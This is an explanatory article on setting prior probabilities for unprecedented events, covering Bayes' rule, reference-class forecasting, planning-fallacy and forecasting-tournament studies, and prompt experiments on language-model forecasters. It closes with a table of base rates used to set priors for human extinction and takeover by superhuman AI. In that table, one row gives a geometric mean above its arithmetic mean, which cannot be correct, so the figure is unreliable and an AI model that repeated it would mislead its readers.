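# Setting Priors for Unprecedented Events, and the Difference Between a Reference Class and an Intuition

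## Priors, base rates and the outside view

A prior probability, or "prior", is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a stated body of evidence. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. For an event with a long record, such as a house fire, a forecaster can take the prior from that record. For an event that has never happened, the forecaster still needs a starting number, and it is often hard to say where that number came from.

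A typical remark in such cases is "This would be a rare, surprising sort of event, so the prior is low." In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on how people argue about AI forecasts, Kokotajlo (2021) lists a very similar remark among things he had heard in conversation. He adds that some of the people who said it were relying on raw intuition, with no past cases in mind.

When someone gives an unprecedented event a low probability because it would be "rare" or "surprising", a listener can't tell whether the number is based on a count. "Rare" normally describes a frequency, which requires two counts: how often the event occurred and how many occasions there were on which it could have. A doctor who calls a side effect rare has at least rough figures for both. If the event has never occurred, the first count is zero and the second depends on what the speaker treats as an occasion, which might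 be a year, a research programme or an invention. Probably few people who call such an event rare have decided this. "Surprising" describes how the speaker would react, not a frequency. The low number may still be a sensible place to start.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

It matters where the number came from, because a low prior can outweigh quite strong evidence. Bayes' rule, the arithmetic for revising a probability, makes this easy to see in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is a single multiplication:

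$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim after taking the evidence into account.

If a claim has a prior probability of 1% and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds that it is true rise from 1:99 to 10:99. That is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%, so the claim is still probably false despite good evidence. Counts give the same result. If 100 of 10,000 claims are true, and evidence of this strength turns up for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, then 50 true claims and 495 false ones will have such evidence. About 9% of those 545 claims are true.

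The same evidence raises a prior of 10% to about 53%, and a prior of 0.1% to about 1%. Two people who agree on the strength of the evidence can therefore end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of more than fifty. Reaching even odds requires a likelihood ratio of 9 for the 10% prior and 999 for the 0.1% prior.

A prior is always relative to some piece of evidence. Suppose a second piece of evidence arrives, and it also has a likelihood ratio of 10, even for someone who already knows the first. The odds rise from 10:99 to 100:99, or just over 50%. The 9% that was the posterior after the first piece of evidence is the prior for the second, so "my prior is 9%" is incomplete until the speaker says which evidence it already includes. Someone who forgets that the 9% includes the first piece of evidence may multiply by its likelihood ratio again and also arrive at 50%, but by counting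 the same evidence twice.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who says the prior for a new technology is 1% might mean the chance before knowing anything about the technology, or the chance before the latest results. If the speaker means the first and the listener hears the second, the listener will leave out the earlier evidence, which the 1% doesn't include.

### Reference classes and the curriculum team

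When there is a record of similar cases, the obvious way to set a prior is to count their outcomes. A reference class is a set of past cases that are judged similar to the one at hand and have countable outcomes. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred. If 30 of 200 comparable projects collapsed, the base rate of collapse is 15%.

The best-known illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. He tells the story in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a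 finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and the team's expert on curricula, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he couldn't think of one that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average.

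The team talked this over for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country, the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the textbook.

The story is a little too neat to be good evidence for the method. Fox was working from memory, so his base rate was rough. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and argues for the method on general grounds. The published versions also differ slightly. An earlier one, reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, has "an even chance of failure" instead of Fox's 40%, perhaps to allow for a below-average team or perhaps because of rounding. The story is better as an illustration of how someone can know about similar cases and not use that knowledge in a forecast. Fox had known about the other teams all along, but his own first estimate was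 as hopeful as everybody else's.

That earlier telling is from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which also gives the standard definitions of the two ways of forecasting. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the paper at length in a blog post, *Beware the Inside View* (2007). A forecaster who takes the inside view concentrates on the case at hand: the plan, the obstacles, possible scenarios and current trends. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of that and looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". People tend to forget the second step in this definition, which is to ask where the present case would fall among the others. Fox did this when he placed the team slightly below average.

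A reference class can be small and informal. *Inside Outside View*, a reference page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, describes someone who can do a fifth of a project in a day and so expects to finish in five days. The same person might notice that they finished every previous project just before its deadline. This one is due in thirty days, so the outside-view forecast is thirty days.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department, distinguishes the inside view from the outside view, but calls them the "internal approach" and "external approach". Accounts of who coined the later names differ. Kahneman credits himself and Amos Tversky, while Lovallo says in an interview for McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with them in about 1993.

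The 1977 report also explains why plans run late. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many of them. For example, if there are ten independent hazards, each with a 7% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 52%. A planner can correctly judge each hazard improbable and still be more likely than not to hit one. The record of similar buildings already includes these mishaps, even the ones no planner would have thought to list.

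A forecaster who starts from the base rate can still use the details of the case. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor from which the forecaster adjusts, and Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure for the adjustment. Suppose a publisher's expert reads a manuscript and predicts sales of 12,000 copies, when books of that type sell 4,000 on average. The expert estimates how often he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. If the answer is 80%, the index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect foresight. He then keeps 60% of the gap between his prediction and the average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If his impressions were worthless, the forecast would be the average, 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion and said it had not been systematically evaluated.

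Kahneman and Tversky also considered an objection that matters a great deal for unprecedented events. A forecast that leans towards the class average will rarely predict an outcome outside the range of past cases. They accept this, but answer that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly marking many ordinary cases as exceptional. The 1993 paper concedes more bluntly, in a passage included in *Beware the Inside View*, that the outside view "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events" but does well with common ones. That looks like a fair trade for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but much less so for someone asking only about a single exceptional event. Giving a probability instead of a best guess helps somewhat, since a forecast of 1% allows for the event. But the 1% has to come from the past cases, and if none of them contains anything like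 the event, it isn't obvious how it could.

Kahneman and Tversky warn that base rates and priors are not the same thing. Base-rate data are information about the outcomes of similar cases, while a prior is whatever the forecaster believed before the next piece of information came in. In the curriculum story, the team's guess of two years came first, so that was the prior, and Fox's base rate was the new evidence.

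A reader argued in a comment under the forum post *The Outside View's Domain* that a forecaster who stops at the base rate is in effect claiming that the details make no difference, or p(H | D, I) = p(H | I), where H is the hypothesis, D the details and I the background information. Bayes' rule applied to all the facts gives the same answer however one divides them into background and details, but if the details are dropped, the answer depends on the division. One of Kahneman's own examples shows this. A woman lives in New York City, and her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team. If the city is the background and the son a detail to ignore, the best guess of her height is the average for women in New York. If the son is the background and the city the detail, the best guess is the average for mothers of basketball centers, which is presumably a good deal higher. The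 objection has less force against the original method, which adjusts for the details afterwards, than against quoting a base rate and stopping there.

### From counted events to unprecedented ones

Counting past cases helps forecasters more with some events than with others. Some events are rare but well counted. Very few novels sell in enormous numbers, but a publisher with sales records can look up what share of hard-cover novels did, and there will be little dispute about the answer.

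Other events have never happened but belong to a class whose past cases someone has counted. A company developing a wholly new product has no earlier examples of it to average, and the costs of other inventions may seem too different to be useful. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that the company forecast the percentage by which the cost will exceed the budget, instead of the cost itself. Overruns depend largely on how realistic the planning was, and planners are much alike from one technology to the next. The company can therefore estimate the chance of a 50% overrun from how often other development projects went that far over budget.

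Some events have no agreed reference class. The 1977 report calls such problems "essentially unique" because little or no information about similar outcomes exists, so the expert can rely only on the case itself. Its example is predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found.

These are points on a scale, and people can disagree about where an event sits. Someone might object that leukaemia is one of many diseases for which doctors have sought a cure, and start counting; someone else might reply that diseases differ too much for the count to mean anything. Kahneman and Tversky discuss an intermediate case, England's share of the world market in personalised urban transport in the year 2000, for which there were no data in 1977. They proposed combining counting with judgement by taking England's share of the market in various technologies at the time, adjusting for the long-term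 trend in its trading position, and asking how transport was likely to compare with the rest.

As people found new uses for the method, they applied it to cases further along this scale. In a mailing list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. The question is reasonable, but while curriculum teams resemble one another fairly closely, it is much less clear which innovations are similar to a given new one. The arrival of artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of work, the subject of many of the conversations Kokotajlo had in mind, is even further along the scale.

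A starting number for an event at that end of the scale can come from four sources. Someone in 1977 who wanted the chance of a leukaemia cure within ten years, for example, could still count cases, by taking other diseases that doctors had set out to cure and finding the share they cured within a decade. They could use an ignorance prior, which comes from one of several formal rules statisticians have for spreading probability over the possibilities when nothing relevant is known. They could build a model of the parts, such as a 50% chance that researchers find a promising drug in time and a 40% chance that such a drug then proves effective, which together make 20%. Or they could use an intuitive prior, which is a judgment of how likely a cure feels, with no cases or explicit model behind it.

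## What has been tested about forecasting from reference classes

Forecasting from past cases has a good reputation, mainly because of experiments on student deadlines, cost records for railways and roads, and a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. More recently, researchers have tried advising language models to forecast this way. Much of this work measures how badly people forecast without a reference class, and less of it measures how much a reference class helps.

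### Student deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students also gave one date for if everything went as well as possible and another for if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

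On average, the students predicted they would take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date. Their worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and slightly more than half missed those too. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer.

Although the students misjudged how long a thesis takes, they were fairly good at predicting who would finish before whom. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predicting the class average for every student would correct the error in overall length but lose this ranking, which is a reason to start from the base rate and then adjust for the details.

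This first study only measured the bias. In the fourth, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimism disappeared in that group. Having the experience isn't enough by itself. Students in the third study thought aloud while predicting, and they talked mostly about their plans. When students explained earlier failures, they blamed outside, temporary or one-off causes. For example, an academic who got nothing done last weekend because the in-laws were visiting can still expect a productive weekend now that they are away.

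In the fifth study, other people predicted when a student would finish a task. They made more use of the student's past experience but erred in the other direction, overestimating how long the task would take.

People's tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take is well established. In the second study in *The Planning Fallacy*, according to lecture slides by Brunnermeier (2008), more than 100 undergraduates predicted when they would finish two tasks in the coming week. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists further studies that found people underestimating a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. There is less evidence that the outside view, or forecasting from a reference class, corrects this bias. That evidence also comes from a favourable case, because a student's own record with similar assignments is close to an ideal reference class. *Planning Fallacy*, a blog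 post that cites the experiments, calls the outside view a "fairly reliable" fix, provided that the task is broadly similar to a class of earlier projects.

### Cost overruns and the uplift

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that inflation-adjusted costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Rail lines carried on average about half the passengers planners had forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved over the 70 years covered by the data.

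Flyvbjerg argues that bad data and crude models can't explain the errors in cost forecasts. They would produce errors that scattered around zero and shrank as methods improved, but the observed errors were mostly in the same direction and stayed the same size. The remaining explanations are optimism and promoters deliberately understating costs to win approval. An adjustment based on the outcomes of past projects corrects for both, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one caused the errors.

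The adjustment is called an uplift, a percentage that planners add to their own cost estimate. Suppose a city is planning a subway line and has the records of 20 comparable lines. The planners work out by what percentage each line exceeded its forecast and put the 20 figures in order. They then decide what risk of going over budget they can accept. If the answer is 10%, they find the overrun that only two of the 20 lines exceeded and add that percentage to their estimate. More generally, if $F(x)$ is the share of past projects whose overrun was at most $x$, and $r$ is the risk the planners accept, the uplift $u$ and the budget are

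$$F(u) = 1 - r, \qquad \text{budget} = \text{estimate} \times (1 + u)$$

In the subway example in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), keeping the risk of a cost overrun to 10% requires adding 68% to the estimate, so a $1 billion estimate becomes a $1.68 billion budget. Planners willing to accept an even chance of an overrun would add the median overrun instead, which is lower.

The uplift multiplies the planners' own estimate, so the method assumes that they made it in the same way as the planners of the past projects did. If they lower their estimates because they know that someone will add 68%, the past overruns are no longer a good guide.

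A planner can also adjust the uplift for a project that seems safer or riskier than the rest of the class, as Fox did when he placed the curriculum team slightly below average. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this adjustment can bring back the optimism unless the planner has objective evidence for making it. The five-step version of the method in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) includes essentially the same correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for the publisher's manuscript. According to the same paper, the hardest and slowest part of the method is getting valid data on past projects.

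Governments took up the method quickly. The UK's transport department and Treasury decided to use it in 2004, with uplifts based on data from 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) is a later application.

None of this tests whether the new forecasts were more accurate. Flyvbjerg notes that none of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so their data measure only the error of the usual method. A large improvement seems likely, since a forecaster can remove much of a steady 44.7% error by adding a similar amount to the estimate, but this assumes that future railways will overrun roughly as past ones did.

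Flyvbjerg cites psychology experiments as direct evidence. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their average expectation was 20% lower, though still overconfident.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best experiment on human forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years.

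In the first year, 1,593 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree received probability training, scenario training or no training. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. Another 653 people bet on outcomes in a prediction market, but the paper leaves out their results. Over the two years the project scored forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

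Each training module took about 45 minutes. The probability module told forecasters to consider reference classes. It also told them to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, to extrapolate trends, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. The scenario module taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, avoid predicting too much change and check that their probabilities were consistent.

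Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome $i$, take the probability $p_i$ that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the sum:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $o_i$ is the 1 or 0. Lower is better. If someone says an event is 90% likely and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

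The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score works out as

$$2(p - q)^2 + 2q(1 - q)$$

The first term is zero only if the forecaster says $p = q$. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty, which nobody can avoid without better information. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the scale of the scores in its review of the tournament. Someone who makes every prediction with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. With 93% confidence and accuracy, the score is about 0.13, close to that of the best individuals. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

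A good score can also mean that the questions were easy. If a fifth of the events in a category happen, someone who knows only that rate and forecasts 20% every time also averages 0.32. The problem is worst for very rare events, where saying "almost certainly not" every time earns an excellent score. Because of this problem, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares each model with the base rate for the same group of questions.

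The table gives the average scores that Mellers and colleagues report for people who worked alone, grouped by how far into a question's open period they made the forecast.

| Forecasters working alone | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
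| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Probability training lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.04, or 6% to 10%, which is a good result for 45 minutes of training. The overall effect was statistically significant in both years and persisted when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how early and how often people forecast. Talent and teamwork made a bigger difference. The "superforecasters", the top 2% from the first year, worked together in elite teams and scored 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07 in the same three periods.

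We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from reference classes, because everyone in the probability group received the whole training package. Scenario training also improved accuracy, though by less, which suggests that part of the benefit didn't come from reference classes.

Mellers and colleagues suggested that training might help most in the first days of a question, before much news had come in, because it taught people to consider several reference classes. The scores don't clearly support this. In the first year, training helped people working alone as much in the middle period as in the first week. In the second year, the effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle period, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week (0.40 against 0.38).

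AI Impacts reports that in later years of the project, the organisers asked trained forecasters to tag their written explanations with the principles they had used, and that forecasters tagged 69% of the explanations. "Comparison classes" was the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is encouraging, but the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. They may have done so mostly on questions where a good class was easy to find, and those questions may have been easier anyway. The better forecasters may also have used comparison classes more often.

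AI Impacts also cites an earlier tournament, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003. Simple algorithms beat every group of experts in it, and AI Impacts treats this as strong evidence for the outside view. But some of those algorithms just extended the recent trend of the case in question, and Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 definition puts current trends under the inside view. The result is evidence against relying on expert intuition, but it isn't clear that the algorithms won because they used reference classes.

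### Language models told to start from the base rate

Researchers can isolate the effect of one piece of advice much more easily with a language model, because they can put the same question to it with and without the advice. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes became known in December 2024, after its training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts added to or changed its wording.

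Schoenegger and colleagues count only the squared error on "yes", so their Brier scores run from 0 to 1 and are half what the tournament's scoring would give for the same forecasts. A minus sign in the table means the prompt improved accuracy.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Change in score, main analysis | Change in score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 |
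| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | Estimate several classes and weight them by how informative they are | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | Start from a prior and update it on each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. An improvement of 0.011 is therefore about 5% of a fairly poor score. No prompt produced a statistically significant improvement in the main analysis, which accounted for differences in question difficulty and model ability. The first two prompts did in a simpler analysis, but it treated all the forecasts as independent even though the four models answered the same 100 questions, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

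The harm from the Bayesian prompt was significant in both analyses. The prompt also made the models' answers more extreme, at an average of 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. Another possibility is that the models counted the same evidence twice. They answered from memory, so the "new" information they updated on was already available when they chose the prior and may have influenced it.

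In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts reliably helped. Combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning changed the score by −0.004, and combining it with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. All six models date from 2024, and later models may respond differently.

By 2026, some researchers were telling every agent they tested to start from a base rate, so their tests can't measure the effect of that advice. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 past Polymarket events using only news from before each forecast date. The prompts in all three test conditions include the heading "Set the outside view first", followed by an instruction to anchor on the base rate for the relevant reference class. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper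 on training forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, contains the same instruction word for word.

The *Forecast-Dojo* results show that the outside-view instruction isn't enough by itself. Without research tools, four of the 12 models scored worse than if they had given every possible answer the same probability. With access to news, all 12 improved and beat that benchmark. The best score was 0.546 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 0.498 for betting-market prices at the time, although traders may have had information that the agents lacked. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls for experiments that remove one component of an agent at a time, because an apparent gain may come from the search tool, the prompt or the way forecasts are combined. An experiment of that kind on the outside-view instruction would be useful.

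### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these forecasts were for events only weeks or months away. The tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418, and the events in *Forecast-Dojo* all opened and closed within three months. Railways take years to build, but a railway cost forecast predicts how the work will go once somebody has decided to do it, not whether anyone will ever build a railway. AI Impacts notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty.

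The organisers also chose questions that suited a test. According to AI Impacts, they looked for tournament questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%, which excludes anything a sensible person would put at one in a thousand. Ye and colleagues dropped events that were already nearly certain according to the market, and events for which their news archive held too little evidence. These choices are sound for comparing forecasters, but they make the results weak evidence about how well people forecast when there is little evidence and the forecast depends mostly on the starting number.

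Nearly all the cases had a usable reference class. Students had handed in assignments before, and prime ministers often lose office. A city building its first subway has no record of its own, but other cities do. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view is most valuable for projects like this, which use familiar technology but are new to their planners. Like Kahneman and Lovallo, he accepts that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes, and he adds that a suitable class is harder to find for a new technology.

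Neither Mellers and colleagues nor Schoenegger and colleagues report separate scores for events without precedent. Such events were probably few, and some were easy to forecast. One question for the language models was whether anyone would develop a vaccine against *Fusobacterium*, a kind of bacterium, by 15 December 2024. That would have been a first, but the question came from a set dated 8 December, and forecasters didn't need a reference class to doubt that it would happen within a week.

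AI Impacts argues that the lessons of the tournament carry over to some extent. The results suggest that people give up on the outside view too soon when they insist, as they often do, that a situation such as the war in Syria is unprecedented and that historical averages are useless. Forecasters who did well on some questions also tended to do well on quite different ones, which suggests a general skill more than one specific to geopolitics. This is a good reason to look for a reference class before declaring that there isn't one. AI Impacts concedes that the research doesn't directly show whether the method works for the events it cares about, those involving advanced AI.

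Even with a suitable class, a count of zero causes trouble. The prompts in *Forecast-Dojo* include a formula for turning a historical count into a probability: if an event happened $k$ times in $n$ years and $t$ years remain, the chance that it happens in the time left is

$$1 - e^{-kt/n}$$

If an event has happened three times in 20 years and six months remain, the formula gives about 7%. If it has never happened, $k$ is 0 and the formula gives exactly 0, however long the record is. Ye and colleagues also tell the agents never to answer 0 unless the outcome is impossible.

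## Choosing a reference class when every candidate fits badly

A forecaster has to decide which past cases to count. The choice is fairly easy for railways and student theses, but an unprecedented event may have a dozen candidate reference classes, none a close match, with base rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has an unlimited number of properties, so it belongs to an unlimited number of classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. In one of Venn's invented examples, nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both classes, so he can't decide from those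 figures whether to go.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. He recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. When someone belongs to two overlapping classes and there are no statistics for the overlap, he thought no formula could settle the matter and the only option was to collect more data. In Venn's example, that means finding out how consumptive English people fare in Madeira, but nobody can collect the equivalent data for an event that has never happened.

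Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem more precisely. It arises for a case $e$ and an outcome $F$ when $e$ belongs to two classes, $S_1$ and $S_2$, neither of which contains the other, and

$$\Pr[F \mid S_1] \neq \Pr[F \mid S_2]$$

A puzzle from the philosophy of law illustrates the difficulty of choosing a reference class. A thousand people are at a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if the reference class is attendees, 10% if it is Boy Scouts and 33% if it is Canadians.

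You can work out the answer from the numbers in this version. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If twenty people had paid instead of ten, either answer would fit the counts and the puzzle would work as intended.

Sometimes one class is clearly better than another. Roth and Tolbert also discuss the historian John Hope Franklin, who was walking through his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have been relying on a real frequency. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, so she ignored a much more informative class, the people at the club who weren't in uniform.

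The problem might seem to affect only people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main accounts of probability have versions of it too:

- On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, so someone has to decide what the cases are. If the cases are "cure" and "no cure", the chance of a cure is 1/2. If they are "cure by drug", "cure by transplant" and "no cure", it is 2/3.
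- On the logical account, a probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, and it changes with the evidence someone chooses to include.
- On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A coin toss may have one tendency when we describe it only as a toss and another when we specify the speed and height of the throw.
- On the subjective account, a probability is a degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs will do, the problem disappears, but so does any explanation of why people should act on those beliefs. If we add the rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, someone has to choose the frequencies.

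Hájek admits that some versions of these accounts avoid the problem, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability, the probability of A given B, as basic, whereas textbooks usually define it from the plain probabilities of events. On his view, "the probability that Alfred didn't pay" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris" without a starting point. The probability is 99% given that Alfred attended and 10% given that he is a Scout, and the two figures don't conflict.

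This removes the puzzle about which number is true, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't tell an usher whether to stop Alfred, because the usher still needs to know which conditional probability to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Another philosopher had suggested that doctors should treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief, and Devanesan replies that they would still have to decide which facts to base that belief on.

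### Narrow classes and broad ones

A life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year can look at past customers who resembled her. Roth and Tolbert point out that if the insurer requires them to match her in every respect, nobody will be left to count. Loosening the requirements brings in more people, but they are less like Alice, and there are many ways to loosen them.

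The trade-off can be written as a sum of two errors. Let $p$ be the chance for the case at hand, $q$ the long-run rate in the class and $n$ the number of past cases. If a forecaster uses the observed rate as the forecast and the past cases are independent, then on average

$$\text{squared error} = (q - p)^2 + \frac{q(1 - q)}{n}$$

The expected squared error of a reference-class forecast is the sum of two terms, one from dissimilarity and one from having few cases. Suppose the true chance is 20%. A narrow class has exactly the right rate but only five cases, so its expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.032, a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. A broad class has 500 cases but a rate of 10%, so its expected squared error is about 0.010, a typical miss of about 10 points. The broad class gives the better forecast even though its rate is half the true chance, and the narrow class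 would need about 16 cases to match it.

The forecaster can't do this calculation for an unprecedented event. They know the number of cases, but the dissimilarity term depends on $p$, which is what they are trying to find. A large class can therefore look precise when almost all of its error comes from dissimilarity.

Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Mellers, thinks people should look for reference classes anyway, because uniqueness is a matter of degree. One of his examples is the 2015 standoff between Greece and its creditors, which raised the possibility of Greece leaving the euro. Good forecasters, he says, search creatively for comparisons and ask how often this sort of thing happens in this sort of situation.

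A Greek exit from the euro in 2015 fit into several reference classes with very different rates. No country had left the euro in roughly 230 country-years of membership. But currencies shared by several independent states have often broken up. The rouble zone collapsed in the early 1990s, and the Czech and Slovak currency union of 1993 lasted less than six weeks. A forecaster could also use standoffs between indebted governments and their creditors, many of which end in a late deal. Greece reached a deal that summer and kept the euro. This doesn't show which class was right, since even a forecaster who gave exit a 30% chance expected Greece to stay.

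Tetlock has not always been so confident about the example. A chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mentions Greece leaving the eurozone while discussing what people can do "when reference classes do not exist". The two positions may be compatible, because no country has left the euro but some have left other shared currencies. Whether Grexit has a reference class then depends on how loose a match someone will accept.

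### Classes for extinction and takeover by AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to do this for an unprecedented event. It collects dozens of base rates that might bear on superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board, and uses them to set priors for two outcomes. The first is that such an AI causes human extinction. The second, which the paper calls takeover, is the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that the AI would end up controlling. A takeover figure of 20% is therefore a share of resources, not the probability of a coup, and the AI might even use those resources to benefit people.

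The table gives his extinction figures for the first fifty years. Each row summarises several estimates, and he gives two averages because the estimates differ so much.

| Reference class | Rate used as a stand-in for human extinction | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological war | Estimated chance that the threat ends humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
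| Newly arrived intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance that an incident kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
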